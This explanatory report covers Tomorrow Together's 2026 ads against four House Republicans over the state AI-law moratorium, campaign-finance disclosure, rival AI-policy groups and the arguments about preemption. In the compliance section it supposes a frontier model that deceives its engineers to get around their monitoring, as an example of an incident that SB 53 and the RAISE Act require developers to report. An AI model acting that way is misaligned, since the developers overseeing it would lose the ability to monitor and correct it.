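# The Tomorrow Together Ads Against Four House Republicans Over the State AI-Law Moratorium

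## The ad campaign and the vote it attacked

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a new Democratic group called Tomorrow Together put $4 million into ads against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. The ads attacked their May 2025 votes for a large budget bill. One provision of that bill, the moratorium, would have stopped states for 10 years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at artificial intelligence. It never became law, because the Senate removed it less than six weeks later by 99 votes to 1. All four representatives lost their seats on 3 November, in a strong election for Democrats.

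The moratorium relied on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, so Congress can set aside state rules in any field where it has the power to legislate. Usually it replaces them with federal rules. For example, federal law bars most states from setting emissions standards for new cars, and a federal agency sets those standards instead. The moratorium was unusual because it would have suspended state AI laws without putting any federal AI rules in their place.

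Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, published in the last week of the campaign, described preemption as a "wonky, niche policy issue" that had become a core theme of ads in battleground states. She presented the Tomorrow Together campaign as one of a few real tests of whether anxiety about AI affects how people vote.

### Tomorrow Together and its money

Tomorrow Together is a super PAC, a political committee that may accept donations of any size from individuals, corporations or labor unions and use them to urge a candidate's election or defeat. It cannot give money to a candidate's campaign or coordinate with one, according to *Who funds Lower Costs Now?*, a page on PaidForPolitics, a website that compiles federal campaign filings. Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit what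 corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court extended this to donations, reasoning that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does giving money to a group that only spends independently.

The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that favors stricter campaign-finance rules, counted over $180 million that AI developers and a handful of key individuals gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. Its report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. These donors want different things, and not all of the money was for blocking state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025. By comparison, Tomorrow Together entered with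 a few million dollars.

The two founders of Tomorrow Together come from different wings of the Democratic Party. Rob Flaherty was President Joe Biden's digital strategy chief, and Karthik Ganapathy was communications director for Senator Bernie Sanders. They launched the group in September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which summarized a Politico report published the same day, 13 October. The campaign against the four House members was the group's first.

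Beating four Republicans was only part of the purpose. Democrats disagreed among themselves about how to treat the technology industry, which had moved toward Donald Trump in 2024, and some of the party's own largest donors had funded super PACs that wanted lighter AI rules. Flaherty and Ganapathy hoped to persuade their party that candidates gain from a populist line against the industry. Flaherty told Politico that the campaign was "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". (As an experiment it had an obvious weakness, since nobody kept a comparable set of districts free of the ads.)

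Ten days after the election, as Democrats met in Denver to celebrate their gains and plan for 2028, the group announced a research program on how to talk with voters about AI, with $1.1 million in initial funding. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the group spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who called for more regulation.

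Raw Story, Curi and ABC News name no donors behind the ads. The place to look for them is the group's reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law. The group files those reports on two schedules.

Independent expenditures are a legal category of spending that urges a candidate's election or defeat without coordination with any candidate. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, groups report them within 48 hours once they reach $10,000 and, in the last 20 days before an election, within 24 hours once they reach $1,000. The reports cover what a group bought and which candidate it supported or opposed.

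Donors' names are disclosed in periodic reports. For the 2026 midterms, the last report before election day was due on 22 October and covered money received up to 14 October. The next, due on 3 December, covered money received up to 23 November. A donation that arrived on 15 October could therefore pay for ads that voters saw that month, while the donor's name was not disclosed until a month after the election.

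The gap between reported spending and disclosed fundraising can be large. Lower Costs Now, a much bigger super PAC that spent almost entirely for Democrats, had reported $77.7 million of outside spending by 13 November, while its fundraising reports, which stopped at 14 October, showed only $50.2 million coming in. In *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms*, Cook (2026) described newly formed groups that spent heavily in the final days while their donors were still unknown, and noted that this is legal.

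Tomorrow Together had less opportunity to use that delay than a group formed in the last week of October, because it already had a $4 million campaign in hand on 13 October. Anyone who had given by 14 October should be listed in the report due on 22 October, and later donors in the December report, so the names should be in the public record by now.

A super PAC's filings may not identify the original source of its money, because it has to disclose its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that may not have to disclose its own. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quoted a New York Times report on a cluster of Democratic super PACs that had received at least $26 million from a weeks-old nonprofit that is now the subject of a watchdog group's complaint. Political Wire's item does not name the super PACs or connect Tomorrow Together with them.

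### The four targets and the ads

The four districts are in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, all swing states in presidential elections. Each of the four Republicans won in 2024 by less than four percentage points.

| Representative | District | Area | In the House since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derrick Van Orden | Wisconsin's 3rd | Western Wisconsin, including La Crosse and Eau Claire | 2023 |
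| Juan Ciscomani | Arizona's 6th | Southeastern Arizona, including part of Tucson | 2023 |
| Rob Bresnahan | Pennsylvania's 8th | Northeastern Pennsylvania, including Scranton | 2025 |
| Tom Barrett | Michigan's 7th | Lansing and the country around it | 2025 |

These races were competitive regardless of AI. In Wisconsin, Van Orden faced Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat he had narrowly beaten two years before. Lopez-Stane (2026), in *In western Wisconsin, Democrats seek to flip what was once one of…*, reported that Cooke saw Van Orden's loyalty to President Trump as his weakness. AI added another line of attack to a race in which that loyalty was already a theme.

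Some of the ads warned that AI chatbots could leave children "groomed" and "manipulated", then attacked the targeted Republican for blocking state safety laws. Others linked the same vote to data centers, lost jobs, and "the end of the world". According to Raw Story, all of them ended with the tagline "Lining their pockets, emptying yours."

To be persuaded by the chatbot ad, a parent needs only to believe that a state might pass a law to protect children and that the representative voted to stop it. The end-of-the-world ad has to connect a vote on state law to a catastrophe, which is harder. The tagline shifts from safety to the cost of living and the suspicion that somebody is getting rich. It is unclear whether "their" means the technology companies or the politicians.

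The group targeted the vote partly because, in its polling, blocking state AI laws was even less popular than building data centers. Flaherty called the subject "a nitroglycerin issue". The four campaigns did not immediately answer Politico's request for comment. When the measure was before Congress, Republicans defended it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state AI rules that could slow innovation.

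Neither Raw Story nor Curi reports whether the ads ran on television, online or both, or how the $4 million was divided among the districts. An even split would have been $1 million each, a substantial but not dominant amount in a House race. In Ciscomani's district, the main Democratic and Republican House super PACs had together spent about $1.47 million by 14 September, according to The Downballot's *2026 major House group independent expenditures tracker*, and the most expensive weeks of the campaign were still to come.

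### One House campaign or two

On 13 October Raw Story, following Politico, reported that Tomorrow Together was spending $4 million against the four House Republicans. On 29 October Curi reported in Axios that the group was launching a $4 million campaign against the same four. The two stories could describe the same $4 million or separate sums totaling $8 million.

They almost certainly mean $4 million. Between the two dates, on 23 October, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported a further $2.5 million in ads against two senators. It described the group as "moving into Senate races", which implies that its House campaign already existed. The two amounts add up to $6.5 million, the figure the Associated Press gave after the election for the group's midterm spending. A second House buy of the same size would have brought the total to $10.5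 million.

The second story also has a simple explanation. Axios had an exclusive on new polling from the four districts, and it covered the ads alongside the polling.

However, this calculation uses round numbers, and a press total may be based on what a group planned to spend. The timing is also unclear. Curi wrote on 29 October, five days before the vote, that the group "plans to run" the ads, while the earlier account describes the spending as already under way two weeks earlier. The timing matters for judging whether the ads changed votes, because millions of Americans vote early and an ad that first appears in the last five days misses many of them. The FEC's independent-expenditure reports are the authoritative source for both the timing and the sum spent in each district, since they record purchases by date and candidate.

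The Senate ads targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, who was running against the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Tomorrow Together was a very small spender in these races. By late October outside groups had reported spending $112.3 million against Husted, according to Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads*, a page on a website that analyzes political advertising. Even if Tomorrow Together had spent all $2.5 million in Ohio, that would have been little more than 2 percent of the total. Unlike the four House members, both senators had voted to remove the moratorium, as had nearly everyone else in the Senate.

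### The moratorium in Congress

The moratorium was part of the bill that contained most of President Trump's domestic program: tax cuts, cuts to Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and new money for defense and border enforcement. Republicans held narrow majorities in both chambers and expected no Democratic votes, so they used budget reconciliation, which allows a bill to pass the Senate by simple majority if its contents are budgetary. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Senators can challenge any provision in a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy aim. If the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

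Supporters had a reason to put the moratorium on state AI laws into a tax and budget bill: it could then pass the Senate without the Democratic votes it would have needed as a separate bill, as long as it qualified as a budget measure.

The moratorium began in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, whose Republican leaders released their part of the bill on 11 May 2025. The committee approved that part 30 to 24, on party lines, on 14 May, after an overnight session spent mostly arguing about Medicaid. The House Budget Committee, which had to combine all the committees' work into one bill, rejected the package on 16 May, when several Republicans held out for deeper spending cuts. It passed the package two days later, 17 to 16.

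The full House passed the bill early on the morning of 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present". No Democrat voted for it. Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett all voted for it, and this is the vote the ads refer to. The House held no separate floor vote on the moratorium, so members could vote for or against it only as part of the whole bill. With a one-vote margin, any of the four could have defeated the bill by switching to no.

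Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, was the provision's chief sponsor in the Senate. A flat ban on state laws looked vulnerable under the reconciliation rules because it neither raised nor spent money. So on 5 June Cruz published a version that made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up the money. After further negotiation over the rules, the text tied the condition to $500 million in new broadband funds.

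That dealt with the procedural problem, but political opposition had spread among Republicans as well as Democrats. The most important Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium from 10 years to five and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. But the exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics pointed out that a company could claim almost any law it disliked did so.

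Blackburn abandoned the deal after about a day, on 30 June, and joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, behind an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 before dawn on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

The 99 votes against the moratorium show that hardly anyone in the Senate wanted to be on record defending it, but not that all 99 senators disliked the idea. Cruz was among them, as Curi notes, though he had spent a month trying to save the provision. Once Blackburn abandoned it, senators who would have accepted it the day before had little to gain by voting to keep it and good reason to join the winning side.

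Later on 1 July the Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and President Trump signed it the next day. Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett also voted for that version, which contained no moratorium.

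## The case for making the vote an election issue

Flaherty and Ganapathy claimed that the House vote of May 2025 was wrong and that attacking it would win votes for Democrats. A Democrat could accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

The charge against the four representatives starts from the fact that Congress had passed no general AI law when the House voted. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported the following February that Congress had still passed no major AI legislation. It had acted on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed three days before the House vote, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Broader rules for chatbots, or for the companies that build the most advanced models, were therefore coming from the states. The four voted to stop the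 states from enforcing such rules for 10 years, with no federal rules to replace them.

State laws passed since the House vote strengthen the charge. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the moratorium would have erased California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate developers of the most advanced models, before they took effect. She adds that Illinois would not have the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of those developers. The representatives were not voting against any of these laws in particular, but the moratorium would have lasted until 2035 and covered laws the states passed in the meantime.

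One reason for voters to care about the provision, even though the Senate removed it, is that the White House kept pursuing the same goal. According to Trahan, it next tried to add the ban to defense legislation. After that failed, it told the Justice Department to challenge states with their own AI laws. Congress may well vote on preemption again, and a representative's last vote on it is a reasonable guide to the next one.

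The argument that the attack would win votes starts with public opinion. Ganapathy told Politico that Republicans were "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue", meaning that about four in five voters agree on it. The group relied on its own polling, which was consistent with data from David Shor, a Democratic analyst.

A popular position does not help a party much if voters associate it with both parties or with neither. When voters trust one party more on a subject, that party gains whenever the subject is in the news. Political scientists call this advantage "issue ownership". Flaherty thought nobody owned AI yet. He told the Associated Press afterwards that it was "a jump ball" at the start of the election cycle because voters did not know whom to trust.

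If Democrats waited, Republicans could claim the issue first. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. In March 2026 a coalition of conservative groups that included the Heritage Foundation began a campaign for AI safeguards and planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

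Ganapathy also argued that there was "zero risk to being anti-Big Tech CEO at this moment". The wording matters, because his target was the executives and not the technology. A Democrat can attack the heads of AI companies while using their products or welcoming a data center to the district. (The ads were less careful, since some of them also played on fear of data centers.)

The main risk to a candidate was retaliation from the industry. Leading the Future, the largest industry-funded political network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat in June 2026. Bores lost, but the race is weak evidence that supporting regulation loses votes. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a rival network spent about $15 million supporting Bores and that the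 winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

By October the danger had shrunk. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal campaign filings that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. "Zero risk" was an exaggeration for 2026 as a whole, but it was nearly accurate for a close House race in the final weeks.

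All this was aimed at other Democrats as much as at voters, which is what Flaherty meant by calling the ad buy partly an experiment. Swing districts suited that purpose because a Democrat who wins around Scranton or La Crosse with a populist message against the technology industry is more likely to persuade nervous colleagues than one who wins in Brooklyn. But the win would look just as persuasive if the Democrat would have won anyway.

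### Democrats who work with the industry

Many Democrats needed persuading, and some of the party's best-known governors had been courting AI companies. Josh Shapiro said in September 2025 that "the future of AI will run through Pennsylvania" while promoting investments in the state by Amazon and others. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) placed him and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan among the Democrats who had welcomed the industry, in contrast to others in the party who wanted to slow it down and regulate it more.

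Bresnahan's district is in Shapiro's state and Barrett's is in Whitmer's, so in two of its four races Tomorrow Together was attacking a Republican for siding with companies that the Democratic governor had invited in. A governor can want data centers and also want the state to keep its power to regulate AI, but the combination is awkward for a party that hopes to be the one voters trust on the issue.

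House Democrats had a similar argument over who should write their policy. In December 2025 their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a commission on AI with co-chairs who included Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer. In Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026), advocacy groups warned that the co-chairs' ties to the industry were a potential conflict of interest and complained that Lieu had cautioned against moving quickly on regulation. Heer's *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (2025), in *The Nation*, said more bluntly that the party's leaders were following the money instead of the voters.

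Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the start of November 2026, including $20 million to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and $20 million to its Republican arm, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The network endorsed Democrats in safe seats, including Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*, so candidates did not have to oppose regulation altogether to take the industry's support. Leading the Future wanted them to support a single federal policy in place of state-by-state rules.

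That was enough for the party's populists to object. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published a coalition letter urging Democrats to disavow the network's support on the grounds that Trump's biggest backers were funding it.

Others looked for a middle position. In July 2026, former officials from the Obama and Biden administrations started the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left view of AI before 2028. They planned to hold listening sessions around the country and take what they heard to Washington, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

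Democrats would also go only so far in the populist direction. Bernie Sanders had called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one of nearly 20 possible presidential candidates gave a direct answer when asked whether they agreed. Tomorrow Together's message was easier to adopt, because a candidate could attack the executives and defend state laws without taking a position on whether development should stop.

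### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Two other groups wanted stricter AI rules as much as Tomorrow Together did, but neither confined its attacks to Republicans.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the nonprofit Public First Action. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists among the group's priorities more public visibility into AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless a strong federal standard comes with it. In an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Carson said that if Washington could agree on a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". His objection to the moratorium would therefore be that it took power from the states without setting a federal standard in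 return.

The group's best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. Both gifts may pay for public education and policy work, but Anthropic (2026) states that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The gifts can still support election spending indirectly, because they free other donors' money for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

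After Anthropic's first gift and before its second, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. More than $60 million of that must have come from other donors, whom a nonprofit of this kind does not have to name. In its tally of AI money in politics, the Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's contributions as industry influence, just like those from the other side. Anthropic has a commercial stake in how the government regulates AI, whichever rules the company favors.

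Public First Action funds elections through three super PACs. According to Koltai's reading of the filings, published the day before the election, it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. The bipartisan PAC then sent $4 million to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one. The Democratic arm received more than twice as much as the Republican arm, but the network spent about $15 million on the Bores primary alone. If most of that came through the Democratic arm, as one would expect in a Democratic primary, the network had more left for Republicans than for Democrats in other races.

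Its ads also differed from Tomorrow Together's. In Texas the network supported a Republican House candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, with ads that Koltai found did not mention AI. Public First's super PACs praised or criticized Trump depending on which voters they were addressing. This approach can help allies win and earn their gratitude, but it doesn't show that voters will reward a candidate for supporting AI rules, which is what Flaherty and Ganapathy wanted to prove.

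Guardrails Alliance is closer to Tomorrow Together in outlook. Two Democratic organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched this super PAC on 18 June 2026 with money from technology workers, labor unions and parents. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) reported that the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. But a month later, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had less than $400,000 in its account. Much of the $5 million may have been pledges.

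Guardrails Alliance put $250,000 behind Bores in June. On 7 October it announced $1.2 million in online and streaming ads against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in California. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, notes that Gomez's opponent was a democratic socialist. California puts only the top two primary candidates on the November ballot, so attacking Gomez could not hand the seat to a Republican.

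Guardrails Alliance thus chose its targets by who supported them, while Tomorrow Together chose its targets by their vote and party. This approach also let Guardrails Alliance hurt the industry without winning any election. It had helped organize technology workers against Leading the Future, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to the network after pressure from such workers. The donation was more than six times the cost of Tomorrow Together's whole House campaign.

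### Whether one-party attacks make AI law harder to pass

Attacking only Republicans could make it harder to pass an AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump will be president until January 2029, and Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats therefore cannot pass an AI law he opposes without many Republican votes, and Republicans may be reluctant to help with a cause that Democrats have used to take their seats.

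Public First's founders come closest to making this argument. Stewart has said that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues". In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Potential allies include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan that summer. The bill contains safety and transparency requirements for AI developers.

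Tomorrow Together's Senate ads are the strongest evidence for the worry. Gold reported that the group was spending against Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, who had both voted to remove the moratorium. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that voting against the moratorium offers no protection from an attack over AI.

Proponents of the ads reply that staying friendly with Republicans had not produced a law either. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2025 and 2026, but Congress passed no general AI law, and the administration tried more than once to block state AI laws. Fear of being seen on the wrong side did work, they argue, since the moratorium collapsed in the Senate once its supporters no longer wanted to defend it in public. On this view, a representative who has watched four colleagues face attack ads over preemption will be more careful the next time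 it comes up.

Trahan's experience supports part of the reply. She wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, but she says its requirements once seemed the best she could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress. With Democrats about to control both chambers, she is rewriting it to go further. Her new version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order a company to pause a model if the company fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. Four weeks after the election, she still wrote of an "emerging bipartisan consensus" on such risks, so the campaign had evidently not persuaded her that Republican support was gone.

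The reply is convincing for the House ads, because the four members had voted for the moratorium, if only as part of a much larger bill. It does not work for the Senate ads, because deterrence requires treating politicians differently when they vote differently, and Husted and Marshall were treated the same as the four House members despite voting differently.

Public First's approach also has a weakness, because its allies can lose. According to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. In a year like 2026, a group that funds candidates in both parties can end up with few allies in one of them.

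### What Democrats concluded from the election

Tomorrow Together's founders felt vindicated. "I'd rather be us than them", Ganapathy told the Associated Press in mid-November, when the group announced its research program at the What's Next conference in Denver. Flaherty said that Democrats now led on an issue that had been open at the start of the cycle. Although the group had just spent millions of dollars on the issue, he credited Trump's opposition to regulation with making the choice clear to voters.

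With this program, the group is looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election, but it also expects events to make AI a more important issue before then. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, said there could be "more and worse AI incidents in the next year" and that the group wanted to be ready to act if they happened.

Others drew broader conclusions. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The progressive organizers Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro argued in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that technology companies and their executives had put hundreds of millions of dollars into both parties and mostly lost. Trahan thought it was obvious that "candidates who promised rules on AI won". She cited exit polls and the more than 40 local ballot measures on data centers, nearly all of which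 the developers lost.

The ballot measures are good evidence that voters are hostile to data centers, but they do little to show that this hostility helps Democrats. At a panel a week after the election, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily observed that places that voted to restrict data centers showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). If Republican areas restrict data centers and keep electing Republicans, the issue is as widely shared as Ganapathy said, but Democrats do not yet have an advantage on it.

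Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, was more cautious on the same panel. He said the voters he met felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI had done. He did not see the local votes as a national mandate against data centers, because some parts of the country want the investment.

The party's possible presidential candidates are already taking positions on AI. Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, wrote in late November that AI would be a threshold issue in the 2028 race. The candidates will have to offer something beyond opposition to the industry, and the party has little ready, especially on jobs. When the panel's moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, he mentioned retraining and possible rules on AI-related layoffs,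 which he admitted would be hard to enforce. "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet," he said.

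## The case for blocking state AI laws

Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI is a national business and that 50 legislatures should not each write rules for it. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills that state lawmakers had introduced that year. Jay Obernolte, a committee member, said the moratorium would give Congress time to write a federal framework. In the Senate, Ted Cruz used the early internet as his model. The Clinton administration had regulated it lightly, and in 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access, at first for three years and later permanently.

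Republican leaders kept this position after the Senate voted down the moratorium. In July 2026 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

### The patchwork argument

A company that puts a chatbot on the internet offers it in every state. If the states disagree about what the company must test, disclose or prevent, it can either keep a separate version for each state, which is expensive, or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Sam Altman told Cruz's committee in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. In December 2025, President Trump wrote that nobody could expect a company to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something.

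Defenders of preemption also object that when an AI company follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, a California law can decide how it treats customers in Wisconsin, who can't vote for California's legislators. This objection would apply even if California were the only state with an AI law.

Some Democrats shared the worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but he warned in a signing statement that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, and he urged Congress to act instead. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect.

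Opponents first replied that the 1,000 figure counted bills rather than laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Some covered only state agencies' use of AI or one narrow harm. That May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties told Congress that states had been dealing with specific abuses, such as AI-made sexual images and deceptive election material, while Congress had put no comparable framework in place. In June, about 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter opposing the moratorium.

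How much a patchwork of state laws costs a company depends on which of them it has to follow. The California and New York laws that people cite most often are probably the weakest examples for the moratorium's defenders.

### Two examples of compliance

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained one of the most advanced AI models. During ordinary use, its engineers discover that the model has deceived them to get around their monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the company 15 days to report this to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the company 72 hours to report it to a new office within the state's financial regulator.

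The company can meet both reporting requirements by writing one report within three days and sending it to two places. Each law also requires it to publish a safety framework, but one document can cover both if the lawyers check it against each list of requirements. New York also requires the company to register. These duties cost little for a company of this size, and companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of them.

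Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it adds a required annual independent audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is a real expense, but a federal audit rule would impose it too. Differing state laws would add to that cost only if another state required a second audit to a different standard.

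New York's law resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to. Before she signed it, she pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, according to CNBC. Leading the Future then supported the final version, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto cited that support when he denied that the group opposed state laws. States can therefore reduce the patchwork of AI laws by copying each other. But nothing obliges the next governor to do the same, so a company planning several years ahead cannot count on it.

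The patchwork argument is stronger for small companies. Take a ten-person firm that sells software for screening job applications. An employer in New York City may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must tell candidates about it at least 10 business days in advance. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify people when they use AI in hiring decisions, but does not require such an audit. California requires employers to keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years. These rules have no $500 million threshold to protect the firm. The duties fall mostly on employers, who will expect the firm to supply the audit, the notices and the record-keeping.

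The moratorium's defenders care about this burden because large companies can absorb it and may even benefit if it keeps new competitors out. Venture capital firms have an interest in making this argument because they own stakes in many small AI companies. Opponents usually reply that state lawmakers can exempt small firms or adopt common standards without losing their power to legislate. A faulty program also harms the applicants it rejects regardless of the size of the company that made it.

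### China and time for Congress

The industry also argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow American AI development and give China an advantage, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Trump made the same argument in November 2025, when he called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. This argument depends on the assumptions that the American lead is small, that state laws delay new models, and that even a short delay could harm the economy or national security.

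The second assumption is doubtful for the laws that exist. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require documents and reports, which a company can prepare while it trains a model. Chinese companies face requirements too. Since 2023 they have had to register many public chatbots with the government after a security assessment. Defenders have a stronger argument when they cite bills that nearly became law. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, a much stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A company might reasonably want protection from the next such bill, but a ban on nearly all AI-specific laws goes much further.

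Obernolte's argument about giving Congress time is stronger. A federal law is easier to write before the states have built their own agencies and companies have adapted to each state's rules. The pause would also spare companies from preparing for state laws that a federal law might soon replace.

But the moratorium did not require Congress to use the time to legislate. Marsha Blackburn gave this as her reason for abandoning the compromise with Cruz, saying that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections for privacy and for children online. She had reason to be skeptical, since Congress had debated a national privacy law for years without passing one. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also asked congressional leaders to remove the provision.

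A pause would also have weakened the case for a federal law. AI companies want relief from state rules, so they have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange. If Congress gave them that relief for 10 years and asked for nothing, they would have much less reason to bargain, and Democrats and Republicans who wanted stronger rules would have little to offer them.

Defenders of the moratorium answered that fraud, civil-rights and other general laws would still have applied to AI. But those laws have no clear equivalent to the duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act create, such as reporting a dangerous incident before anyone is hurt.

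### Preemption after July 2025

Efforts to block state laws continued after the Senate's vote on 1 July 2025 ended the moratorium. That November, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it could carry a provision that might fail on its own. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected again. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

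Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. The order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States on that list could lose some federal broadband funds, much as in Cruz's version of June 2025. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules but exempt some, including those on child safety.

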